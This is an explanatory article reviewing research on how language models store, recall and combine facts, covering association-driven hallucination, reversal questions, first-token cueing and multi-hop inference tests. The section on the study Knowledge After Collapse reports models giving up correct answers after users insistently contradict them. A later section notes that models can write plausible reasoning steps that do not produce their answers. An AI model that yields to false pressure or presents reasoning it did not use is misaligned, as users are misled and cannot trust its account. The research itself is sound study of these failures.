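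A higher count for the wrong answer doesn't prove that the association caused the error. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) causally links properties of the training text to models' predictions. Kang and Choi also tried to reduce the bias by training GPT-J further on a set of facts with the most frequent pairs removed. It learned more of the rare facts in that set but did no better on other rare facts.

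### One mechanism for inference and hallucination

An association can also support a sound inference. Someone who lives in Paris probably speaks French, even if no text says so. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that a single mechanism, out-of-context reasoning, produces both such inferences and hallucinations. The model draws a conclusion by connecting things learned from separate training texts. Whether the conclusion is sound depends on whether the connected concepts are causally related.

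The researchers further trained five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They divided a list of invented names into five groups and assigned each group a pair of facts, such as living in Paris and speaking French. The training sentences stated the first fact for everyone but the second for only 20% of people. The researchers then tested whether the models predicted the second fact for the other 80%.

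In one version, the researchers paired cities with their real languages. In the others, they paired cities with the wrong languages, or made up links between countries and programming languages, professions and colours, or sports and music. The table shows the average rank of the expected answer among ten candidates, with 0 as the top rank. Ordering the candidates at random would give an average of 4.5. A model that had learned only which five candidates were the right type of answer would average 2.

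| Pairing | Gemma 2 | OLMo | Qwen 2 | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City and its real language | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| City and a wrong language | 0.19 | 1.33 | 4.55 | 2.10 | 1.18 |
| Country and programming language | 0.19 | 0.15 | 3.63 | 1.48 | 0.77 |
| Profession and colour | 1.64 | 1.84 | 0.82 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Sport and music | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.63 |

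All five models almost always put the real language first. They also learned most of the arbitrary links, with averages below 2 in 17 of the 20 cases. However, OLMo's 1.84 for professions and colours is barely better than knowing the type would give. As few as four people per group with both facts were enough. The real pairs had an advantage because the models had already learned from their original training that Parisians speak French.

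Huang and colleagues also give a mathematical explanation, based on a very small, one-layer model. Part of this model multiplies two tables of numbers. When the researchers trained the two tables separately, the model extended the link to new people. When they trained a single merged table instead, the model memorised the training facts but did not extend the link, even though the merged table could represent everything the separate ones could.

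The difference comes from which solution training favours when several fit the data. Training a merged table tends to lead to a small Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. When the tables are separate, training tends to give their product a small nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. A small nuclear norm favours rows that repeat the same pattern.

As a toy example, suppose the rows of a table are two people and the columns are "lives in Paris" and "speaks French". The first row is (1, 1), and the second is (1, x) because training never mentions the second person's language. The Frobenius norm is √(3 + x²), which is smallest when x is 0, so minimizing it leaves the missing entry empty. The nuclear norm is √(3 + x² + 2|x − 1|), which is smallest when x is 1, so minimizing it fills in that the second person speaks French. The calculation would be the same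 if the second column were "codes in Java".

For the one-layer model, the researchers proved that the expected answer for a new person leads every other answer by at least

min(√(m_train / m_test), 1)

on a scale where answers seen in training lead by at least 1. Here m_train is the number of people in each group whose second fact appears in training, and m_test is the number whose second fact does not. With 20% and 80%, the lead is at least √(1/4), or 0.5. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the facts are causally related. Large models have many layers, so the proof does not establish that they work the same way.

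Calling the arbitrary conclusions hallucinations also requires some outside knowledge. If every Parisian whose programming language appears in the training text codes in Java, the text gives some reason to expect that the next one does too. We know the link is spurious because we know how people learn programming languages. To tell whether a model has learned this too, a tester needs cases where following the association would give the wrong answer.

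### Sentence structure as a cue

The grammar of a question can also suggest an answer. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The second question is nonsense, but its words follow the same sequence of parts of speech as the first.

Researchers further trained OLMo 2 models on about 21,600 examples in which each kind of fact had its own grammatical pattern. Each sentence said only that two names were connected, so nothing but the pattern hinted at the subject area. The 13-billion-parameter model completed 94% of the training sentences correctly, but only 40% when the same pairs of names appeared in a pattern from another area. Its accuracy was still 93% when key words were replaced with their opposites and the usual pattern was kept.

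But random words in the usual pattern reduced it to 13%. Grammar alone was not enough in this experiment, and the "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" example is more extreme than the typical result.

Shaib and colleagues also tested models without giving them this training. When GPT-4o judged the sentiment of tweets using reworded instructions, its accuracy was 69% for instruction patterns classed as familiar and 36% for the others. This evidence is weaker because the researchers didn't know which patterns GPT-4o had trained on. They classed a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with its original wording, and a model that fails with one wording will often fail with a close variant, whatever role the grammar plays.

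### Associations that override a condition

A model sometimes gives the usual answer even when the question rules it out. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), gives the example of choosing between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi as the physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity. A model may still choose Einstein because his name so often appears with the theory. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues, describes a similar effect in which a model's dominant knowledge obscures less prominent knowledge.

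Each of the 2,925 questions gave a description that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. Models without web access chose between the two names. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. More reasoning cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2%, but it made little difference to GPT-5.2 and slightly increased Gemini's error rate. Gemini had helped write the questions, which may have affected its score.

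The researchers also asked about the deciding fact separately for each scientist. With little reasoning, Claude answered both questions correctly in 76% of cases but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases, and these wrong choices made up 61% of its errors. Some of the correct answers to the separate questions may themselves have been guesses, so the share of errors Claude made despite knowing the facts could be lower than 61%. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, six of the eight model settings produced no errors.

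The models weren't simply choosing the more famous name. With more reasoning, GPT-5.2 was wrong 8.2% of the time when the wrong scientist was the more famous one and 13.5% of the time otherwise. Hu and colleagues suggest that the errors come from links between particular people and particular awards, institutions or fields. They couldn't check this against the models' training text, which is secret. In their mathematical account, they also assume that the rest of the prompt does not change the balance between the two candidates, which comes close to assuming the result.

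A second set of 500 questions needed no knowledge of individuals. For example, when asked how to get to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, since people usually walk such short distances, but the car has to be there to be washed. Gemini got 3.6% of questions of this type wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. The researchers designed the questions around tempting wrong answers, so these rates don't apply to everyday requests.

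## Rewording and reversing the question to test recall

A person who knows that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club can name the club for almost any wording of the question, and can usually name Oasis when asked which famous band first played there. Testers can check a language model in the same two ways, by rewording a question and by reversing it so that the old answer becomes part of the question.

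Reversing a question tests recall more strictly than rewording it. A model can guess Sweden from the surname Lindgren, but nothing in the word "Vimmerby" suggests Lindgren. A model that can name the children's author born near Vimmerby in 1907 must therefore have stored at least a link between Lindgren and Vimmerby. Rewording catches fewer guesses, because a model that associates Barack Obama with Chicago may answer "Chicago" however the tester asks for his birthplace. Similarly, when Saynova and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on invented people, it ranked the same answers highly under at least five wordings.

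Failing either check is weaker evidence than passing it. In 2024, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse": a model trained on "A is B" often can't supply A when asked about B. A model that can't name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk may therefore still have stored the fact.

### Encoded facts and known facts

Calderon and colleagues built a test, WikiProfile, to separate facts a model has not stored from facts it has stored but can't produce. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in their training text. Each fact connects a subject with an object that the Wikipedia passage names later. In the Oasis example, the band is the subject and the club is the object. Every fact comes with ten questions:

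- Two passage questions show the model the original text up to the object. One asks it to continue the text, and the other replaces the unfinished sentence with a question.
- Two direct questions ask for the object in different wordings, without the passage.
- Two reverse questions ask for the subject, also in different wordings and without the passage.
- Four multiple-choice questions repeat the direct and reverse questions with options.

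The passages average 116 words. One, about the Scottish band Love and Money, lists three founding members and breaks off at "along with bassist", and the model has to supply "Bobby Paterson".

Thirteen models answered every question eight times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers. The grade of a question q is

g(q) = c / (c + i)

where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. Answers that are only partly right, or that commit to nothing, don't count. Three correct answers, one incorrect one and four that don't count give a grade of 0.75. The two definitions are then

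encoded: ∃ q ∈ E such that g(q) > 0.5

known: ∀ q ∈ Q, g(q) > 0.5

E contains the two passage questions, and Q contains the two direct and two reverse questions. A fact counts as encoded if the model usually answers at least one question in E correctly, and as known only if the model usually answers all four in Q correctly.

Suppose a passage about Oasis breaks off at "played their first gig at the", and a model writes "Boardwalk club" five times out of eight. It has encoded the fact, even if it fails the other passage question. Suppose it also answers both wordings of "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" correctly every time, but names Oasis only four times out of eight when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Four out of eight is not more than half, so by this definition the model doesn't know the fact.

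The models answered the direct and reverse questions both with and without written reasoning, the intermediate text that a model can produce before its answer and that the study calls thinking. They always answered the passage questions without it, so that they could not work out the missing words step by step. This gives five profiles:

- Direct recall: the model has encoded the fact and knows it without reasoning.
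- Recall with thinking: the model has encoded the fact but knows it only with reasoning.
- Recall failure: the model has encoded the fact but doesn't know it even with reasoning.
- Encoding failure: the model has not encoded the fact and doesn't know it.
- Inference without encoding: the model has not encoded the fact but knows it with reasoning.

### How the models did

The table gives the percentage of facts with each profile.

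| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.2 | 12.6 | 11.4 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.4 | 13.0 | 18.1 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0 | 19.2 | 26.9 | 8.4 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
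| GPT-5-mini | 43.5 | 20.3 | 19.0 | 14.0 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1 | 14.6 | 28.1 | 14.9 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 35.3 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 had encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98%. But without reasoning, GPT-5 failed to recall about a third of all the facts despite having encoded them, and Gemini 3 Pro about a quarter. Models trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of such facts by reasoning. Calderon and colleagues conclude that helping models use what they have stored may now improve accuracy more than making them larger or giving them more data.

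The definitions create part of the gap between encoding and recall. A model with an 80% chance of passing each question independently would pass at least one of two passage questions 96% of the time, but all four of the other questions only 41% of the time. Real results are not independent. Across 104 comparisons, Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording, so a model that passes one wording will tend to pass the other.

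The direction of the question made a clearer difference. Without reasoning, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. Dropping the reverse questions would therefore shrink the gap between encoding and recall, but GPT-5 would still fail to recall about 17% of its encoded facts.

Recall also depended on how well known the subject was. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the obscure ones. A wrong answer about an obscure subject is therefore weak evidence that a strong model never encoded the fact.

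### Right answers without an encoded fact

Inference without encoding accounted for between 0.1% and 3.2% of facts, depending on the model. These answers may be deductions or educated guesses. For example, a model might have stored that Oasis came from Manchester and that new Manchester bands often played at the Boardwalk. It could then guess that Oasis played their first gig there, but the same reasoning would give the wrong club for many other bands. Calderon and colleagues call this profile less reliable and warn that relying on it may promote hallucinations. They add that the model may have encoded some of these facts in a form that the passage questions did not detect.

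The percentages are small partly because the stronger models had few unencoded facts left to infer. GPT-5 had not encoded 4.8% of the facts but still knew about one in six of these. That is 0.8% of all the facts, or only about 17. The sample is larger for GPT-5-mini, which knew about 68 of the facts it had not encoded, or nearly one in five. The largest Gemma model knew about one in fifty of the facts it had not encoded.

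The test also excludes most lucky guesses. A model has to pass all four questions to fit this profile, so a cue that leads from the band to the club but not back is not enough. If a model guesses the club but fails to name the band, the test classifies the result as an encoding failure, while an ordinary test with only the direct question would mark the model right.

"Recall with thinking" may also include some inference. If a model has encoded a fact but needs reasoning to produce it, the reasoning may help it find the stored fact or may derive the answer from other facts. Calderon and colleagues favor the first explanation because the questions need only one step, and because reasoning recovered less than 20% of the facts that the models had not encoded. They acknowledge that inference could also produce this result, since a model that has not stored a fact may also lack the premises for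 deriving it.

The models trained to reason gave correct answers more consistently when they reasoned. Reasoning could also help by varying the answers, which gives a model more chances to hit the right one, but variation alone can't explain the greater consistency. Three of the Gemma models, which reasoned only because they were prompted to, became less consistent.

### Could a model guess the missing words?

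A model might complete a passage from clues in the text without having stored the fact. This would inflate the count of encoded facts and make some missing facts look like recall failures.

The main safeguard was the choice of facts. Calderon and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose blanks that require specific knowledge and to reject easy ones, such as the blank after "Airlink is based in Johannesburg", which anyone can fill with "South Africa". The model then ran three more checks, which kept 12,031 of 33,709 candidates. The researchers later narrowed these down and reviewed the final set by hand.

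Such screening depends on a model's judgment of what is guessable. The instructions include "first modern Olympics" as an example of an acceptable blank, in a statement that the Panathenaic Stadium in Athens hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of those Games. Someone who knows that Athens held the Games could fill in the blank without knowing anything about the stadium.

Forbidding a model to write out its reasoning prevents long deductions, but a guess from association needs no reasoning. The eight-answer rule does not help much either, because a strong association can produce the same answer eight times. For the same reason, it is only mildly reassuring that the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts when the researchers raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99.

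A tester could measure how often guessing succeeds by putting an invented band into the Oasis passage and counting how often the model still writes "Boardwalk club". Even a fairly high guessing rate would not change the strongest models' results much. If guesses succeeded 30% of the time, the usual correction would lower a score of 95% only to about 93%, but it would lower the largest Gemma model's 76% to about 66%.

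### Recognizing an answer the model can't produce

The reversal curse did not appear in the multiple-choice questions. With four options to choose from, nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models had stored the connection in both directions but could not always recall it in reverse.

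Association could explain some of this success. A model can choose Oasis from four bands by linking it to the Boardwalk, without knowing what happened there. The options can also give clues. In one reverse question, the model has to choose the band Bobby Paterson formed with "three former members of Friends Again", and one of the four options is Friends Again, which the question's wording nearly rules out.

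### Giving the model the first piece of the answer

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested in *On the Tip of the Tongue* whether a cue much smaller than a passage can help a model recall a fact. They started the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue, a method called first-token cueing. It imitates a psychology experiment in which people with a word on the tip of their tongue often produce it once they hear its first sound.

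The researchers tested 16 open models with up to 72 billion parameters on three sets of English questions. They left out single-token answers because the cue would have revealed the whole answer. The cue corrected between 40% and 49% of errors in 13 of the models and between 22% and 33% in the three weakest. A random token lowered accuracy in every model, so the benefit didn't come just from having the reply started.

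But the first token is also a hint. Sok and colleagues point out that someone who learns that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris. On the English questions, gains were larger when the first token was longer and so gave away more of the answer. In Russian, where the first token is often a single letter, the gains were among the smallest of the seven languages tested.

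To separate the two effects, the researchers devised a crossed-cue control. They chose questions for which none of the model's likely first tokens could begin the right answer. They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as one whose answer is Paris and one whose answer is London. The model answered each question twice, once with its own cue and once with its partner's. In the main comparison, the probabilities the model had originally given the two cues differed by at most a factor of about 2.7.

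Each token is the right cue for one question and the wrong cue for the other. This cancels out the effect of tokens that make the model confident about what comes next whatever the question, as "Leon" does with "ardo". If cues only hinted at the type of answer, the model should be equally confident after either one.

Models followed wrong cues about as readily as right ones. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters changed its answer after 74% of right cues and 78% of wrong ones. So the fact that a model follows a cue doesn't show that it knows the cue is correct. But the four models in this experiment continued more confidently from the right cue than from the wrong one in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

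Sok and colleagues interpret this as the model recognizing a correct start that it failed to produce. The difference is real but modest, and a confident continuation is weak evidence about any single question. Association may also explain part of the difference. A model that has not stored the host of the 1900 Games may still link Paris with the Olympics more strongly than it links the city suggested by the wrong cue. The control matches the type of answer and the probability of the first token, but not the strength of this link.

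Their other evidence has a similar weakness. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote out its reasoning 16 times, at least one attempt was right for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded only if most of the model's answers to a passage question, given without reasoning, are correct. The paper treats one success in 16 as their criterion, but that is a much lower bar, and a few varied guesses could clear it.

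First-token cueing also requires the tester to know the answer. When the researchers had the same Llama model try 36 possible first characters and choose among the resulting answers by confidence, it improved only about as much as it did with a standard search for likely answers. At least one of the 36 answers was correct for two-thirds of the questions, but the model usually assigned higher confidence to its original wrong start.

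### The effect of the conversation

A model may also fail to produce a fact because of what came earlier in the conversation. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, chose questions that a model answered correctly when they were worded in two different ways. They then contradicted the model up to four times, more insistently each time, until it accepted a particular false answer. From that point they started several separate continuations to see whether the right answer came back.

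The 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 accepted the false answer to 300 of the 313 questions whose answers it had known. In a controlled follow-up on 46 such cases, the researchers asked the same final question after different conversation histories. The model was right 16 times after the full conversation, but 42 times after only the original question and a neutral reply. With no history, it was right 41 times, so the false answer had clearly not erased the fact.

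This result doesn't extend to every model. In the follow-up, the difference between full and neutral histories was not statistically significant for the Qwen and DeepSeek models. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model accepted the false answer in 62 of 67 cases, then gave the right answer in all 62 when asked again in the same conversation. Output format mattered too. In an earlier run with a different format, Llama was right after the full conversation only 7 times out of 46.

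Rewording the final question made little difference, in line with the WikiProfile results. In another experiment, Llama answered correctly in 24 of 47 cases with the original wording and 29 with a new one, but the difference was not significant. The wording of the contradictions mattered more. Models accepted the false answer 13 to 29 percentage points less often, on average, with 12 alternative messages than with the standard one.

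Failing to give the right answer didn't always mean that a model still accepted the falsehood. In an earlier set of 126 cases from five models, the models given the full conversation answered correctly in 68, repeated the false answer in 20, and declined to answer or hedged in 36. Some other apparent failures came from grading. Of eight answers marked wrong that the DeepSeek model gave in fresh conversations, three contained the right answer, but the strict grader rejected them because they were full sentences.

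A user who suspects that a conversation has misled a model can ask again in a new one. Dutta and colleagues tested an automatic version of this. Whenever a model changed its answer, the system asked the question in two wordings, each in a new conversation, and kept the result only if the two answers agreed. This reduced persistent false answers from 2 in 200 to none. But when the user's correction was true, right answers fell from 163 in 200 to none, because the new conversations did not include the correction.

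## Questions whose answer must be worked out from other facts

Astrid Lindgren was born in 1907, and Rudyard Kipling won the Nobel Prize in Literature that year. A model that knows both facts can work out who won the prize in the year Lindgren was born. Testing inference requires questions like this one, in which the model knows both facts but the training text never stated the combination. The tester asks the model for each fact separately, searches the training text for the combination, and checks that the answer is hard to guess.

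The Kipling question itself would probably fail the search, because lists of children's authors often include both Lindgren and Kipling. A model might choose Kipling for that reason alone.

### Removing the shortcuts

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) built a test called SOCRATES, designed to prevent such shortcuts. Each question has a subject, an answer and a middle term that connects them. In the example above, the middle term is 1907. The question doesn't mention it, so the model has to supply it.

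The researchers took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and looked for pairs of well-known facts that people rarely mention together. They avoided questions with few possible answers, such as blood types, and also avoided universities whose names reveal the country. They dropped questions that a model could answer correctly in another way. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born could name the United States because she was born there, without knowing that the year was 1984.

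This produced about 100,000 candidate questions. The researchers then searched 4.8 billion documents from six public training collections and removed every question whose subject and answer appeared in the same document, under any of their names. That left 7,232 questions. For most of the models, these collections were only a substitute for the secret training text.

A model may also guess the answer from the wording alone. To catch this, the researchers also asked each question without the name, using phrases like "in the year the person was born". If a model answered both versions correctly, they excluded the question for that model. They also excluded replies that listed several candidates or wrote out the middle term, because they were testing whether models could combine facts without written steps.

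The score, which Yang and colleagues call latent composability, is

(combined questions answered correctly) / (questions whose two parts the model answers correctly)

after these exclusions. Suppose a model knows both parts of 100 questions and answers 30 of the combined questions correctly, but also gets 10 of those 30 right without the name. Its score is 20/90, or 22%. The check for guessing removes only successes, and some of them may have been real inferences, so it tends to make the score too low.

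### Countries and years

The researchers tested 41 models. The table shows the results for two of the best, both from 2024 and well behind current models.

| Model | All questions | Middle term is a country | Middle term is a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 82.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 84.5% | 5.7% |

The overall scores are low mainly because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as the middle term, and only 166 have a country. If half the questions had used a year and half a country, GPT-4o would have scored about 45%. A single overall score for inference is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the questions were about.

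When GPT-4o could write out its steps, it combined the facts correctly 92.8% of the time. Once a model has worked out the year and written "1907", it only has to recall who won the prize that year. Larger models were much better than smaller ones when they wrote out steps but only slightly better when they didn't.

Yang and colleagues suggest that models do better with countries because training texts more often present facts about countries together. In a smaller model, Mistral 7B, they also found signs of the middle term in the hidden states more often when it was a country. The score for countries stayed high when they extended the search for co-occurrences to the web through Google.

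Names may still have helped the model answer the country questions. Most of these ask for a fact about the country where a university is located, such as the title of its national anthem. A model could infer Sweden from a university's Swedish-sounding name and then give the Swedish anthem, without having stored where the university is. Removing the name from the question can't reveal this, because it also removes the cue. The researchers excluded the most obvious cases and required the model to name the country correctly when asked directly, but it could have guessed that from the name too.

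The researchers also built a set with almost the same mix of question types but no measures against shortcuts, and models scored about three times as high on it as on the filtered set. In an older test, Compositional Celebrities, for 85% of the questions the subject and answer appeared together in at least one document of a single public collection. A high score on an unfiltered test is therefore weak evidence that a model inferred the answers.

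### A combination that never appeared in training

Yang and colleagues had the complete training text, in its original order, for one model, OLMo 7B. So they could be sure that the subject and answer of each question had never appeared in the same training sequence, the stretch of text the model processes at once.

They tested 557 versions of the model saved during training. For 110 questions, the model knew both parts at some point and never appeared to be guessing. It answered 13 of the combined questions correctly at some point, and for 12 of them it had learned both parts first.

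We would expect that order if the model inferred the answers, although single facts are also easier to learn and would usually come first anyway. Testing hundreds of versions also gives a model many chances to be right once by luck. The result still rules out the simplest explanation, that the model had read the answer next to the subject. It also shows that this model could rarely combine facts without writing anything down, since it failed on the other 97 questions in every version.

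### A controlled study with invented people

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, controlled the training text completely by inventing it. They wrote biographies of 100,000 people, giving each person six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. A two-step question might ask for the birthday of someone's friend.

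The researchers divided the people into two groups. All of them had ordinary biographies, but only the first group also appeared in texts that combined facts about two people. Some named the middle person, as in "Anna's friend Ben was born in May", and others didn't, as in "Anna's friend was born in May". Some were in ordinary English and others in a database format. Each person's friends and enemies came from that person's own group, so nobody in the second group appeared in a combined text, even as a middle person.

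The researchers trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on this material, then trained them further on questions about three-quarters of the first group. They tested the models on questions about the remaining quarter and the second group. The table shows how often the models answered two-step questions correctly.

| Combined texts in training | People in combined texts | People absent from them |
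|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 1% |
| English, middle person named | 2% | 2% |
| English, middle person not named | 54% | 1% |
| Database format, middle person not named | 71% | 1% |
| Both formats, with and without the name | 76% | 1% |

(In the first row, no one appeared in combined texts, and the 8% is for the group that did in the other rows.)

In several of these experiments, the added texts made the models forget some single facts about the second group, but this can't be the main reason for the failure. A version with a more modern design, trained on the database format without names, answered 99% of one-step questions about the second group but only 1% of two-step questions. It answered 77% of two-step questions about the first group.

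Even with the first group, the models may have succeeded partly by recall. If a training text said that Anna's friend was born in May, it already contained the answer to a question about that friend's birthday. For both groups, the models also failed on three-step questions, such as the birthday of a friend's enemy's friend. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the combined texts taught the models associations about particular people rather than a general method for combining facts.

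### Whether the two studies conflict

Karmim and colleagues describe exposure to combined texts as necessary for this kind of inference, yet OLMo answered some questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in a training text. But the two studies excluded different texts. The SOCRATES filter removes texts that mention both the subject and the answer, but leaves in any others that combine facts about the subject, such as a profile noting that a scientist was born in the year the First World War ended. Karmim and colleagues' second group of invented people did not appear in any texts of this kind.

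The OLMo result therefore counts against the claim that training must have included the particular combination, but not against the claim that it must have included some combination involving the person. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts that occur together in ordinary long documents could have the same effect as their combined texts.

The middle terms also differed in how widely they were shared. Thousands of universities can be in the same country, so a model has many chances to learn how to get from a university to facts about its country. On average, each invented person was the friend of just one other. Shared middle terms may also have helped models in Huang and colleagues' experiments extend a link between a city and a language to new people. But sharing can't be the whole explanation, because many people share a birth year and models did badly with years.

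The size and training of the models matter too. The invented-people experiments used models with 124 million to 774 million parameters, trained only on biographies and questions about them. Karmim and colleagues argue that a larger model would also fail, because adding parameters cannot supply a missing training signal. But a model trained on ordinary text might learn to combine facts on other subjects, then do the same with facts about a new person. To test this, researchers would have to add separate facts about invented people to a large model's training text.

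Until someone does this, a model's instant answer to a two-step question about an obscure person is reason for suspicion, because the model may have recalled the combination or guessed. Asking for each part separately is a quick check, and asking the model to write out the steps often helps it answer.

### Written reasoning on unfamiliar tasks

Written steps also give the user something to inspect, but a model can learn to write plausible steps without using them to reach the answer. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training models on letter puzzles with two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each main puzzle applied two operations in a row, and the models learned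 to write the intermediate result before the answer.

Models trained and tested on the same combinations of operations got everything right. Models trained on three of the four possible combinations and tested on the fourth got only 0.01% of the full solutions right. Many of the wrong solutions were close, so exact matching overstates the failure. When the test included an operation that was not in the training data, the models got none of the full solutions right.

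The models could also get the steps right and the answer wrong, or the reverse. On the missing fourth combination, they wrote the right steps every time but almost always gave the wrong answer. When the researchers trained a model on the two different operations in one order and tested it on the other, it wrote the wrong steps every time but always gave the right answer. This was possible because the order doesn't affect the result, so APPLE becomes CCYRN either way. A test that scored only the answers would have given this model full marks despite the wrong steps.

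The models also did worse when length or format changed. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, often adding or removing letters to get back to four. Models trained on problems with only one number of steps failed on problems with other numbers of steps. Inserting, deleting or replacing parts of the prompt also lowered accuracy, and insertions lowered it most. With a little further training, however, the models quickly learned to solve new combinations, even when these made up just 0.015% of the further training data.

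Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical bound. With high probability, a model's expected error on a test is at most

R_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

Here R_train is the average error on the n training examples, B is the largest error possible on any example, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Δ measures how much the test differs from the training data, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. If every test puzzle uses a combination that training never included, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B. No error can exceed B, so a bound this high allows any result. The formula is therefore consistent with the failures but doesn't predict them.

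### How far these results apply to large models

The same pattern appeared in models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. Two existing models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, showed similar trends after further training on the puzzles. This makes it less likely that the failures occurred only because the smallest models were too small.

But the models trained from scratch were trained only on letter puzzles with very few operations, and three examples of how operations can combine are not much to learn a general rule from. A large model's training text contains thousands of procedures, combined in many ways. Ruis and colleagues found that documents showing a procedure influenced models' answers to many different questions of the same kind, and a letter puzzle offers nothing comparable. The larger models had already been trained on ordinary text, but their further training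 on the puzzles was still narrow. Recent results in mathematics show that current models do not fail on most new combinations, so the 0.01% should not be generalized to them.

The mismatch between steps and answers matters more to users, because a model's written reasoning is evidence of inference only if the steps are right and the answer follows from them. A reader can check this for a short argument about the Nobel Prize, but it is hard to check for a long one on an unfamiliar subject.

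### Interpolation in the geometric sense

Zhao and colleagues suggest that apparent reasoning may come from "memorized or interpolated patterns", using "interpolated" in its everyday sense. Interpolation also has a geometric definition, which can be checked mathematically for any new case, and almost nothing a model does meets it.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, represent each example as a point given by a list of numbers. A new point x is an interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training points x₁, …, x_N, which means that

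x = λ₁x₁ + … + λ_N x_N

for some weights λᵢ that are all at least zero and add up to one. On a flat sheet, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. The hull of (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) contains (1, 1) but not (3, 3). A point outside the hull is an extrapolation.

The number of dimensions is the number of numbers in each list. As it grows, the hull covers a rapidly shrinking share of the space around the training points. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull approaches 1 if there are more than about

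2^(d/2) / d

training points, and approaches 0 if there are fewer. The result is exact only in the limit of large d, but it gives an idea of the scale. With 20 dimensions, the formula gives about 50 points. With 100 dimensions, it gives about 11 trillion.

Balestriero and colleagues found a similar pattern with real images. They took a random selection of the 512 numbers that a trained image classifier computes for each picture. With 10 of the numbers, 90% of the test images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, lay inside the hull of the training images. With 30, only 1% did. Image classifiers label many new pictures correctly, so lying outside the hull can't be much of an obstacle. The researchers conclude that whether a point is inside the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will handle it.

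Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects that earlier work looked for interpolation in the wrong space. If two training points sit at the ends of a curved path, their hull is the straight line between them, so every other point on the curve lies outside it. But if we describe each point by its distance along the path, they all lie between the two ends. Bonnasse-Gahot trained small image classifiers and compressed 128 of their internal numbers to eight or even four with little loss of accuracy. In the compressed description, most test images lay inside the hull of the training images. Closeness to training images also predicted correct labels better than being inside the hull did.

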